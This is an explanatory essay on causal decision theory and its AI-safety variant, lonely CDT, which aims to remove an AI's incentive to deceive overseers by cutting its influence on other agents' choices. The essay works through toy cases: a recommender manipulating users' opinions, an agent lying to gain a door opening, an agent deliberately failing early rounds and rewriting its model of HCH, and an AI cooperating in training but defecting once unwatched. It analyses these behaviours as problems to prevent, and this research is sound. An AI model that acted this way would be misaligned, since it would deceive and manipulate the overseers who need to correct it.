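# How variants of causal decision theory model the people and agents downstream of a choice

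## Causal decision theory and the events downstream of a choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number representing how good the agent finds it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Most of the difficulty lies in assigning the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His mistake is to take the result as given when his own studying affects it. Causal decision theorists also think it is a mistake to credit an act with outcomes that it is evidence for but does not cause. For example, if a coin of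 unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not cause the second result.

Many of an act's effects depend on how other people respond. When a shop cuts its prices, for example, the result depends partly on what the shop across the road does. An act's effects can also depend on the agent's own later choices. To calculate expected utility, the agent needs some assumption about how all these choices will go. In ordinary CDT, the agent predicts them like any other effect. Several variants instead hold other agents' choices fixed whatever the act, or suppose that those agents want the chooser to do badly.

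The variants come from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, wanted an AI system with no reason to deceive the people overseeing it. They doubted that anyone could define deception well enough to forbid it directly, so they chose a broader property, myopia, that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour. In this literature, a myopic agent is one that does not act for the sake of certain later effects. Limiting how far ahead a system plans would make it myopic, but they had no idea how to set a limit long enough for the system to be useful and too short for it to deceive. They instead restricted the kind of effect the agent considers, so that it decides as if its acts could not influence anyone's choices. Such an agent has nothing to gain from deceiving overseers, because deceiving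 them means influencing their choices. Shimi and Hubinger accepted that it could not even ask a human to open a door.

### Causal graphs and decision nodes

The door is a convenient first case. A man with his arms full stands in front of a closed door, and a colleague sits nearby. He can ask her to open it or keep quiet. A causal graph represents the situation with a node for each event and an arrow from each event to whatever it directly influences:

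request → colleague's choice → door → getting through

The last two arrows run from the man's full arms to his request and from the colleague's mood to her choice. The diagram's arrows never form a loop, so it is always clear which events come earlier in the causal order.

An event is downstream of an act, or a causal descendant of it, if one can reach it from the act by following the arrows forward. The colleague's choice, the state of the door and the man's getting through are all causal descendants of his request. The colleague's mood is not, although it matters just as much to whether he gets through. An act may affect its descendants, but it need not. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, gives an example in which two effects cancel. A variable B copies a variable A, and a third variable takes the value 1 only when A and B differ. The third variable is a descendant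 of A along two paths, yet changing A never changes it, because B always changes too.

Unlike the state of the door, the colleague's choice is made by an agent. A decision node is a point in the graph where an agent chooses, and that agent may be the original chooser at a later time. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such graphs, called causal influence diagrams, to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. The diagrams have decision nodes, utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node represents something the agent can observe when choosing.

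Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user in order to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and also indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers are happy with the direct path but worry that the algorithm could use the indirect one, showing the user polarising material to make his clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues draw the user's opinion as a structure node, even though it belongs to a person. Whoever builds the graph thus decides whether a person appears in it as a decision node, which matters a good deal for any theory with special rules for decision nodes.

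*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagrams to several agents. In its job-market example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system can observe the worker's education but not the worker's temperament, so the graph has an arrow to the hiring decision from education but not from temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. Going to university can therefore benefit the worker only by changing the hiring decision.

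In these graphs, a decision node has no probabilities until its agent adopts a rule for choosing. The rule gives the probability of each choice for each thing the agent might observe. From the worker's side, the firm's rule is a response function, P(*b* | *a*), which gives the probability that the firm, as the downstream agent, makes choice *b* given the worker's act *a*.

### Setting the act by hand

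The man's request has causes, such as his full arms. A passer-by who hears him ask can infer that he is probably carrying something. The man should not reason this way when deciding whether to ask, because asking will not cause his arms to be full. CDT represents this difference with the do-operator, written do(*a*), which means setting the act directly, letting its effects follow and leaving everything else unchanged.

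The do operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, in which an equation sets each variable's value from its direct causes and some background noise. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines do(*x*) as replacing the equation for X with the constant *x* and keeping the rest of the model. Goldszmidt and Pearl used the notation as early as 1992. For a while Pearl also wrote set(X = *x*), according to *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), an early paper that went online long after he wrote it.

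Makhija works through a chain of three variables, A → B → C, in which B equals A plus some noise and C is twice B. Setting B to 7 makes C equal 14 and leaves A unchanged, whereas observing that B is 7 would give a clue about A. In the graph, setting a variable removes only the arrows that lead into it, so it still influences later events. Makhija gives a computer-checked proof that replacing a variable's equation with a constant removes exactly the dependencies that deleting its incoming arrows removes. He also proves that setting a variable cannot alter any outcome that is not downstream of it. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, explains the same idea without equations. One imagines the universe at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

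With the operator in hand, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of each. CDT recommends the act for which the sum is largest. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add whatever the agent has observed before choosing as an ordinary condition on the probabilities. Writing plain *a* in place of do(*a*) gives evidential decision theory, the main rival of CDT, on which an agent also counts what the act indicates.

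Suppose that the door opens with probability 0.8 if the man asks and 0.1 if he does not, that getting through has a utility of 10 for him, and that the embarrassment of asking has a utility of −1. Asking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and keeping quiet has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he should ask. The whole advantage of asking comes from its effect on the colleague's choice.

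There are older versions of CDT that do without graphs, and one of them brings out what the later variants change. Brian Skyrms, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, sorted the facts relevant to a decision into those that the act may influence and those that it may not. Writing K for a full specification of the facts beyond the agent's influence and C for a specification of the facts within it, his formula is

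EU(*a*) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K and *a*) U(C and K and *a*)

The inner sum gives the expected utility of the act under one hypothesis about the facts the agent cannot influence. The outer sum averages over those hypotheses, weighted by probabilities that do not depend on the act. In the door case, the colleague's mood belongs to K and her choice belongs to C. An agent that treats other people's choices as beyond its influence moves them from C to K and can still use the same formula.

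Newcomb's problem shows that CDT holds fixed whatever is not causally downstream of the act. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The prediction is not a causal descendant of the act, so its probability is the same under do(one box) and do(both boxes). If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever *p* is. The predictor may well be an agent, but it has already chosen, and the variants concern agents who choose downstream of the act. Shimi and Hubinger started with puzzles like this one but dropped them because the puzzles did not make clear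 how much ability an agent would lose in exchange for not deceiving.

### Three questions about downstream agents

CDT and its variants agree about upstream events and about ordinary physical effects, such as a door opening when someone pushes it. They disagree about decision nodes causally downstream of the act, and three questions are enough to distinguish them.

In ordinary CDT, a downstream agent can respond to the act. The colleague, for example, opens the door with probability 0.8 or 0.1, depending on whether the man asks. A variant in which she does not respond removes the arrow from his request to her choice in the graph used for the decision. This goes further than the do-operator, which removes only the arrows into the man's own act. The resulting graph can also be false as a description of the world. In a comment beneath Shimi and Hubinger's post, Koen Holtman describes an agent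 of this kind as having two models. One represents the agent's surroundings as accurately as the agent can manage. The other is a copy with some links removed, which the agent uses to work out the best act before performing it in the real world.

After the cut, the colleague in the model no longer responds to the choice, but her node still needs probabilities because whether the door opens depends on what she does. One number must replace both 0.8 and 0.1, and a theory needs a rule for setting it. Lonely CDT (LCDT), the variant that Shimi and Hubinger favour, derives it from a fixed expectation about what the chooser will do.

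A model can treat a downstream agent as neutral or hostile. A neutral agent acts on its own habits and reasons, and the chooser predicts what it will do from what he knows about them. A hostile agent picks whichever option leaves the chooser worst off. The Nash variants assume a hostile agent, but it still matters in them whether the agent responds to the chooser's act. A hostile agent that sees the act first can choose the option that does the most harm given that act, while one that must commit beforehand can only choose the option that does the most harm on average.

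### A seller and a rival

The door case is too simple to separate all the variants, since the man's request can help him only through his colleague. The variants differ more in a case with two markets. A seller can take her goods to the west market or the east market, or stay at home. A rival then goes to one of the two markets. The seller earns 10 if she and the rival are in different markets and nothing if they are in the same one. If she stays at home, she earns 3 wherever the rival goes.

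| Seller's act | Rival goes east | Rival goes west |
|---|---|---|
| Go west | 10 | 0 |
| Go east | 0 | 10 |
| Stay at home | 3 | 3 |

Where the rival goes depends on whether the seller trades. If she trades in either market, he goes east with probability 0.2 and west with probability 0.8. If she stays at home, he goes east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1. The seller knows these probabilities, which are his response function.

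The graph has a decision node for the seller, another for the rival, and a utility node for the seller's earnings. Arrows run from her decision to his and from each decision to her earnings. Her decision therefore affects her earnings both directly and through his decision.

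## Ordinary causal decision theory: other agents respond as predicted

Ordinary CDT has no special rule for other agents, so the seller predicts the rival as she would any other effect of her act. With one downstream agent, an outcome consists of the chooser's act *a* and the other agent's choice *b*, so the general formula for expected utility becomes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*b* | *a*) U(*a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over the other agent's possible choices. The response function supplies the probabilities, and the seller's earnings are the utilities.

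| Seller's act | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Go west | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 | 2 |
| Go east | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Stay at home | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 | 3 |

CDT therefore sends her east.

The answer does not depend on the exact figure of 0.8. Let *w* be the probability that the rival goes west when she trades. Going east is worth 10*w* and going west is worth 10(1 − *w*), so she should go east whenever *w* is above one half. One of the two trips is always worth at least 5, so under ordinary CDT she never stays home as long as the rival responds in the same way to both trips.

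### Where the response function comes from

The seller can learn how the rival responds by watching him, but she may draw the wrong conclusion from her records. Suppose rain keeps her at home and also drives him to the east market, which has a roof. Her records would show him going east whenever she stayed at home, even if he paid no attention to her. To apply CDT, she needs to know what he would do if her act were set independently of its usual causes, such as the rain. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would in principle measure this. The experimenter finds similar agents facing the same decision, assigns each of them an act at random, and records the results. The assignment has to come from outside the situation, so that nobody in it could have foreseen the act and adjusted to it.

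The other method is to work out what the downstream agent would want to do. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes ordinary influence diagrams, which model the decisions of a single agent, from multi-agent ones, which also treat an adversary's move as a strategic decision. In a multi-agent diagram, the adversary's own utilities help determine the probabilities of its moves, while an ordinary diagram has to get those probabilities from somewhere else.

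When agents move in turn, the usual procedure is backward induction. It starts by finding the last agent's best reply in each situation that agent could face, then moves back to the agent before, who takes those replies as given. Consider a simplified version of the job-market example from Hammond and colleagues, in which the hiring system can see a worker's temperament. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The system would therefore hire every hard worker and reject every lazy one, with or without a degree. A worker who knows this can see that going to university would not affect the hiring decision and would lower their payoff by 1 or 2, so neither type should go.

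In the original example the system sees only the worker's education, which makes the calculation harder. If the system assigns probability *q* to the worker being hard-working, hiring is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) and rejecting is worth −*q*, so hiring is better when *q* is above one third. But *q* depends on which kinds of worker tend to go to university, and one worker's act does not determine that. The system's best response to the act therefore depends on the rule that workers in general follow.

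A best reply is normally a definite choice, so probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1 reflect what the chooser does not know about the other agent. For example, the rival might prefer the east market when the seller stays at home, but floods close the east road one day in ten. If she cannot see the road, she can work out that his best reply is to go east with probability 0.9 and to do something else with probability 0.1.

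The assumption that people make best replies may be wrong. Hammond and colleagues' framework allows other assumptions, such as that an agent settles for any option within a fixed margin of the best. Ordinary CDT can use any of them, because it requires a probability for each choice the other agent might make given each act, but doesn't require that agent to be rational.

### A reason to influence other people

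When someone's choice responds to an act, changing that choice is one of the ways in which the act can pay. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely as an instrumental control incentive. Take the best act, and suppose that one variable X behaves as it would have after some other act *d*, while everything else goes on as before. If this changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

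E[U with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[U]

and it must hold for every optimal way of choosing, if there are several.

The seller's best act is to go east, with an expected utility of 8. If she went east but the rival behaved as if she had stayed at home, he would go west with probability only 0.1, and her expected utility would fall to 1. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on his choice. Going east is worthwhile partly because her decision to trade makes him more likely to go west.

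Everitt and colleagues also prove that one can find the possible incentives from the graph alone. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to the utility that passes through X:

decision → … → X → … → utility

"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some choice of the numbers that go with the graph. In the door case, the colleague's choice and the state of the door both lie on such a path, so the man may have an incentive to control either. Her mood is not on such a path, because no arrow leads to it from his request. The criterion treats the colleague and the door alike. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on whether the graph's arrows are correct.

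*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier version of the criterion and illustrated it with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects how many students attend, which affects their test results. The lecturer would also like to control students' illnesses, which keep them away, but the decision has no effect on who falls ill. Only attendance and test results are both useful and possible to control. An older definition required only that control be useful. It implied that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so.

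### A recommender and its users' opinions

The criterion explains why the designers worry about the algorithm that recommends posts. The graph has a path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the clicks, so the algorithm could have an incentive to control those opinions.

Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by changing the reward. A separate model of the user's original preferences predicts how many clicks the posts would get, and the reward depends on the predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the reward anymore. A path through the predicted clicks remains, so the algorithm still has a reason to choose posts the user likes. The prediction must concern the user as he was before he read any of the posts. One way to ensure this is to train the model on how many clicks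 each post gets when it appears by itself.

The algorithm is still an ordinary CDT agent after this change. It predicts the effects of its acts as before, but a different quantity determines its utility.

Whether the change works depends on what the algorithm learns. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, argues that it can fail, but a comment beneath the post gives a case in which it succeeds. In that case, an algorithm picks five posts to offer in turn, and the user leaves the site the first time he does not click. He clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. He clicks on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes him so fond of pandas that he clicks on every later one. Five cat posts bring an average of about 0.97 clicks and five panda posts bring 2, so an algorithm that maximises real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned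 algorithm uses a model of the user's original opinions, which gives each panda post a probability of 0.4 and all five an average of about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

Gorman and Armstrong's own example is a game that sells weapons to its players. A program chooses each newcomer's first opponent. Losing to a strong opponent with an expensive mace convinces the newcomer that the mace wins games, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. The redesigned program is meant to predict purchases as if the newcomer still held his original opinion of the two weapons. But the match also teaches him how to fight with a mace. The program's data never include a player who has the new skill without the new opinion, so it can fit the data equally well by attributing the purchase to the skill, which the redesign leaves in place. It would then keep matching newcomers with mace-wielding opponents. The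 problem does not arise if the expensive weapon is another sword, because a match against either weapon then teaches the same skills.

Everitt and colleagues, replying to Gorman's post, agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went further, since the program could behave just as if it were manipulating the player's opinion on purpose. The theorem still holds, because it concerns an agent whose model has the same arrows as the diagram. But a program that learns its model from data may use the player's skill as a stand-in for his opinion, even if the path is erased from the diagram.

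### Responding to the act and responding to the policy

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing. The seller's policy might be to go west on weekdays and east on Saturdays. The rival can respond to her act, if he sees her cart leave, or to her policy, if he knows her habits. CDT treats these two responses differently, but the graphs used so far cannot show the difference because they have no node for a policy.

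A mechanised causal graph adds the missing nodes. Every ordinary variable gets an extra parent, which determines how the variable depends on its other causes. For a decision, the extra parent is the agent's policy. If the rival both watches the seller and knows her habits, her policy reaches his choice by two routes:

seller's policy → seller's act → rival's choice

seller's policy → rival's policy → rival's choice

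MacDermott and colleagues use graphs of this kind to compare decision theories. CDT applies the do-operator to the act, which removes the arrow from the policy to the act. The policy node keeps its value, and so does everything that depends on it other than through the act. CDT therefore counts the rival's reaction to seeing the cart as an effect of the seller's act, but not his reaction to her habits.

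Suppose a trader's rival cannot see where her cart is heading, and goes west because she has gone west for years and he wants her customers. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should go east today. This is good advice for today, because he has already formed his expectation and her trip cannot change it. If he will hear about the trip and adjust tomorrow, CDT also counts that adjustment as an effect of her trip. CDT leaves out any reaction he would have to her being the sort of trader who goes east when he expects her in the west.

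Hammond and colleagues use the job market to show how much the difference can matter. In their calculation, half of the workers are hard-working. Suppose someone forces a worker to go to university and the firm does not know. The firm keeps its existing hiring rule. University lowers utility by an average of 1.5 across the two types of worker, so the worker's expected utility is 3.5 if the rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if the rule is to reject them. Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this before it chooses a hiring rule. An applicant is then hard-working with probability one half, with or without a degree. This is above the threshold of one third, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

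Hammond and colleagues call the forced attendance a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agents have settled on their rules, and the lottery a pre-policy intervention. In both cases, the hiring system decides after the worker's education. The results differ because the firm knows about the lottery when it chooses its rule, but not about the forced attendance.

A worker who follows CDT takes the hiring rule as given. Suppose the system hires every graduate and hires other applicants with probability 0.2. A hard worker expects 5 − 1 = 4 from going to university and 0.2 × 5 = 1 from staying away. A lazy worker expects 3 and 1, so both types go, and the average worker gets 3.5. If no worker ever went and the firm knew it, the firm would hire everyone and each worker would get 5. No single worker can bring this about by staying away, because the system would apply its existing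 rule to her. CDT is right about the effect of her act, but getting the better result would require changing the policy that the firm responds to.

MacDermott and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that one. Its predictions are right 99% of the time. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes whatever it sees, so the million is rarely there and the agent wins about $11,000 on average. An agent whose policy is to leave the thousand behind whenever the million is present averages $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues describe a form of CDT that recommends this second policy because it applies the do-operator to the policy instead of the act. Using it requires knowing what follows from each policy, which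 an experimenter could find out by randomly assigning policies instead of single acts.

### Requests, lessons and lies

The main argument for the ordinary treatment is that it predicts other agents' responses accurately. If the seller's response function is correct, going east will earn her 8 on average, and neither of her other acts would earn more. A theory that predicted the rival's response less accurately could recommend a better act only by luck.

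Predicting other people accurately also makes cooperation possible. A man lifts one end of a table because he expects his friend to lift the other. A colleague opens a door because someone asked her to, and a lecturer cares about the format of a lecture partly because students decide whether to attend. In each case, one person acts to change what another does, and nobody would object. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* includes a harmless test problem of this kind, in which an agent offers an answer and a human either approves it or does not. CDT gives the answer the human wants, because the approval is an effect of the answer.

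The objection is that the same calculation recommends deceiving people whenever doing so has higher expected utility. Suppose the man at the door could falsely tell his colleague that their manager is waiting for him on the other side. The lie would raise the probability that she opens the door from 0.8 to 0.95. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, against 7 for an honest request, so CDT recommends lying. It would recommend honesty only if lying itself lowered his utility by more than 1.5.

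The disutility of lying might come from his own dislike of it, which would belong in his utilities, or from the risk of discovery. If discovery would lower his utility by 5, lying still has the higher expected utility as long as the probability that she finds out is below 0.3. A man who has no objection to lying as such will therefore lie only to colleagues who are unlikely to catch him. The risk of discovery offers little protection against an AI system that is better at deceiving people than they are at noticing. Everitt and colleagues connect their criterion with Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. In their terms, the system would have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. CDT also fails both problems that Shimi and Hubinger designed to test for deception.

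A defender of CDT can reply that the fault lies in the man's utilities. If he cared enough about honesty, the same calculation would tell him to ask truthfully. This is a reasonable answer for a person, but applying it to an AI system would require designers to write a utility function that penalises all forms of deception. They would need a definition of deception to do that, and Shimi and Hubinger doubted anyone could give one. The causal graph does not supply it, because the honest request and the lie both affect the door through the colleague's choice. Removing the arrow from the man's words to that choice would remove his reason to ask as well as his reason to lie.

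## Lonely causal decision theory: other agents' choices held fixed

An agent that follows lonely CDT (LCDT) decides as if nothing it does could change what any other agent chooses, or what it will itself choose later. It can still consider every other kind of effect, however distant, so it could plant a tree for the shade it will give in thirty years. One reader of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* therefore found the word "myopia" misleading, and one of the paper's authors suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

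### From the full model to a decision

An LCDT agent reaches a decision in four steps.

1. It starts from its full causal model, in which other agents respond to its act.
2. It finds every path from its act to another decision node and cuts the last link on that path.
3. It gives each of those decision nodes fixed probabilities, which no longer depend on the act.
4. It works out the expected utility of each act in the altered model and chooses the best one.

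The last link is the arrow that enters the other agent's decision node. Suppose the seller's cart leaves tracks in the mud, and the rival reads the tracks before he sets out:

seller's act → tracks → rival's choice

LCDT cuts the arrow from the tracks to the rival's choice. The seller can still count the tracks as an effect of her act, which matters if deep ruts would slow her journey home. Arrows between two other agents also stay, so a porter who follows the rival to whichever market he picks still does so in the altered model.

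The third step needs a prior over the agent's own act, written π0. This is a fixed set of probabilities for the acts the agent might take. The agent uses it to average the other agent's responses:

q(*b*) = Σ π0(*a′*) P(*b* | *a′*)

The sum runs over all the acts *a′* open to the chooser. The result, q(*b*), is the probability that an onlooker with the same prior would give to choice *b* before finding out what the chooser did. In the fourth step, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

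EU(*a*) = Σ q(*b*) U(*a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over the other agent's choices. Ordinary CDT has P(*b* | *a*) where this formula has q(*b*). Under LCDT, the act still affects how good each outcome is, but it no longer affects how likely the other agent is to make each choice. One of the authors explained the idea in a comment: the agent supposes that the human has already formed some expectation of what it will do, and that it cannot change that expectation.

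Shimi and Hubinger did not give a method for computing the prior. Holtman pointed out that they also left open whether the prior may depend on what happened before the decision. For example, the seller might use the same prior every day, or one that assigns a higher probability to staying at home when it rains. He thought designers could adjust this dependence, giving up some protection against manipulation in exchange for better decisions.

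The agent cuts the links from its decision to other agents' choices only when it decides. It learns with the full model, so it can discover how people respond to it and predict them more accurately over time. In a comment on the post, Hubinger wrote that an LCDT agent should know these links exist but not care about them. His co-author added that the agent draws its graph before cutting it, so when it decides, it no longer has the information that would show the cuts are false. Critics replied that altering the model this way can make it internally inconsistent.

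The cuts also remove any instrumental control incentive on another agent's choice, because paths from the decision to the utility no longer pass through that choice. Holtman noted this too, but he did not think LCDT would remove every reason to deceive.

### The seller's decision under LCDT

Suppose the seller's prior gives a probability of 0.1 to going west, 0.1 to going east and 0.8 to staying at home. The rival goes east with probability 0.2 if she trades and 0.9 if she stays at home, so

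q(east) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

and q(west) is 0.24. She uses these two figures for all three of her acts.

| Seller's act | Calculation under LCDT | Expected utility under LCDT | What she would really earn on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go west | 0.76 × 10 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Go east | 0.24 × 10 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Stay at home | 3 | 3 | 3 |

LCDT recommends that she go west, where she expects to earn 7.6. But once she trades, the rival goes west with probability 0.8, so she earns only 2 on average. She would have done better to stay at home, and better still to go east, as CDT recommends.

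With a different prior, she could have gone the right way. Let *h* be the prior probability that she stays at home. Then q(east) is 0.2 + 0.7*h*, so going west appears to be worth 2 + 7*h* and going east 8 − 7*h*. Under LCDT, she goes west if *h* is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and east if it is below. If she goes east, she earns the full 8, as she would under CDT.

Learning more about the rival would not help, because she already knows his response function exactly. Her mistake comes from the prior, which gives a probability of 0.8 to staying at home. LCDT never recommends that here because, as under CDT, one of the two trips always looks better to her. If she revised the prior to match what she actually does, her decision would change.

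### When the prior matters

According to Shimi and Hubinger, the prior can affect an LCDT agent's decision only if the agent can influence some later event by a path with no other agent on it, and some agent downstream of the act also influences that event. The seller's earnings meet both conditions, since they depend directly on where she goes and on where the rival goes.

The two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. In the example of the man at the door, let *q* be the fixed probability that his colleague opens it. Asking is worth 10*q* − 1 to him, and keeping quiet is worth 10*q*. His utility depends on both his own embarrassment and her choice, yet he should keep quiet whatever *q* is, because changing *q* changes the value of both acts by the same amount.

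If he gives asking a prior probability of 0.5, then *q* is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. He keeps quiet and expects a utility of 4.5, but his true expected utility is 1, compared with 7 for asking. He has no reason to lie about the manager either, because in his model the lie would embarrass him just as much and make her no more likely to open the door.

LCDT makes no difference to agents who are not downstream of the act. Holtman described a robot footballer who shoots from so close that the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the ball move. No arrow runs from the kick to the keeper's choice, so LCDT has nothing to cut, and the robot predicts the keeper as it would under CDT. Holtman overlooked this until an LCDT author pointed it out. The prior would matter if the robot were deciding how to take a kick that the keeper would remember when facing later ones. For such cases, Holtman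 suggested a random prior, so that the robot could not gain by kicking where the keeper least expected it.

### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger compared decision theories on a set of small problems. Most test whether an agent can still do useful work, and two test whether it will deceive. Each problem comes with a graph that already marks the decision nodes, so the agent does not have to work out who counts as an agent. Some of the problems involve HCH, an idealised adviser made up of a human who can consult copies of that human, who can consult further copies, and so on. In the deception problem, an agent defects when it acts against its overseers' wishes.

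| Problem | What the designers want | CDT agent | LCDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Choose the human's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Iterated imitation | Match the human every time it can | Fails on purpose until the last round | Does so |
| Approval from a human | Give the wanted answer | Does so | Is indifferent |
| Approval from a direct comparison | Give the wanted answer | Does so | Does so |
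| Imitating HCH | Choose HCH's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Deception | Always defect | Defects some of the time | Does so |

In the basic imitation problem, a human takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. The agent earns 1 if it chooses the same action as the human and nothing otherwise. It does best by always choosing the more likely action, which earns 3/4 on average. Choosing each action with the same probability as the human would earn only 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8 on average. The human's choice does not depend on the agent's, so LCDT has no causal link between them to cut and gives the same answer as CDT.

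The iterated version has *n* rounds. In each of the first *n* − 1, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 for matching it. The last round is worth 2*n* for a match. If the agent has failed every earlier round, the human copies its last action, which guarantees the match. Otherwise the human picks at random. An agent that matches the human in every early round has an expected total of

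(*n* − 1) + ½ × 2*n* = 2*n* − 1

while an agent that fails all of them gets 2*n*. With ten rounds, the totals are 19 and 20.

A CDT agent gives nine wrong answers to gain that one extra point. An LCDT agent cuts the links from its early answers to the human's last choice and to its own later choices. In its model, a wrong answer in an early round loses a point and gains nothing, so it answers correctly. Shimi and Hubinger count the CDT agent's behaviour as deceptive. But the problem tests whether an agent will do badly now to influence a person later, which is only one part of what deception usually involves, and nobody in the problem has a false belief.

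The approval problem has two versions, both with a reward of 1 for approval. In the first, a human judges the answer. In the second, approval comes from comparing the answer directly with the wanted one, without a human. LCDT succeeds only in the second. In the first, if the prior gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the LCDT agent expects approval with probability 0.5 whichever answer it gives, so it has no reason to give the one the human wants, even if it knows exactly which one that is. Removing the human solves this only if someone can specify the wanted answer in advance.

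Imitating HCH has the same structure as basic imitation. The agent predicts what HCH would do and chooses the most likely action, and nothing the agent does affects HCH. Both theories therefore give the right answer.

### Changing oneself

Several of these problems also have a version with an extra decision node at the start, where the agent can change the algorithm it will use. Shimi and Hubinger wanted the agent to keep its algorithm unchanged, since an agent that could remove its own myopia would not stay safe for long.

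A CDT agent has no reason to modify itself in the imitation and approval problems. The change could affect the result only through its later choice, which it already expects to make as well as possible by its own standards. In the HCH problem, however, the agent carries a model of HCH, the adviser it is supposed to imitate, and it can also alter that model. Suppose the model gives one action a probability of 3/4 and another 1/4. The agent can earn 3/4 on average by predicting the first action, but it can earn 1 by rewriting the model so that HCH always takes that action, so a CDT agent rewrites the model.

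The humans inside HCH and the agent's own later choice are all decision nodes, so the LCDT agent cuts every link out of the self-modification node. In its model, rewriting HCH changes nothing, so it gains nothing by doing so. Shimi and Hubinger assumed that an indifferent agent would choose whichever option used the fewest resources, and that this would be doing nothing. LCDT does not guarantee that the agent will do nothing, since it could break a tie either way.

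### A forgetful agent in training

The (N,M)-deception problem concerns an AI system that cannot tell whether it is still in training. It passes through N decision points in training, where an overseer is watching, and then M in deployment, where nobody is. At each point it can cooperate or defect. Defecting in training earns it 1 and it stops, while defecting in deployment earns it 4. If it cooperates, it moves to the next point and forgets where it has been. It earns nothing if it cooperates at every point.

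The designers want the agent to defect every time, and to do so immediately, so that its overseers discover the problem while they can still act on it. The payoffs reward late defection, so a patient agent would try to behave well until nobody was watching.

The problem is a variant of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced. A driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. As Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, sets it out, the first exit leads to a disastrous area and has a utility of 0, home has a utility of 4, and a motel at the end of the highway has a utility of 1. If the driver carries on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected utility before setting out is

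4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. He should therefore exit with probability 1/3. The post *the absent minded driver* quotes Aumann, Hart and Perry's statement of the puzzle, which has the same three payoffs and the same best plan.

Shimi and Hubinger say that most analyses of their problem with one training point and one deployment point give a probability of defecting of 1/3. That figure belongs to the driver. Their own payoffs are 1 for defecting at the first point, 4 at the second and 0 for never defecting, where the driver's are 0, 4 and 1. If the agent defects with probability *d* at each point, its expected utility in advance is

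*d* + 4(1 − *d*)*d* = 5*d* − 4*d*²

which is highest when *d* is 5/8. The best plan is worth 25/16, or about 1.56. Defecting with probability 1/3 would be worth about 1.22, and always defecting would be worth 1.

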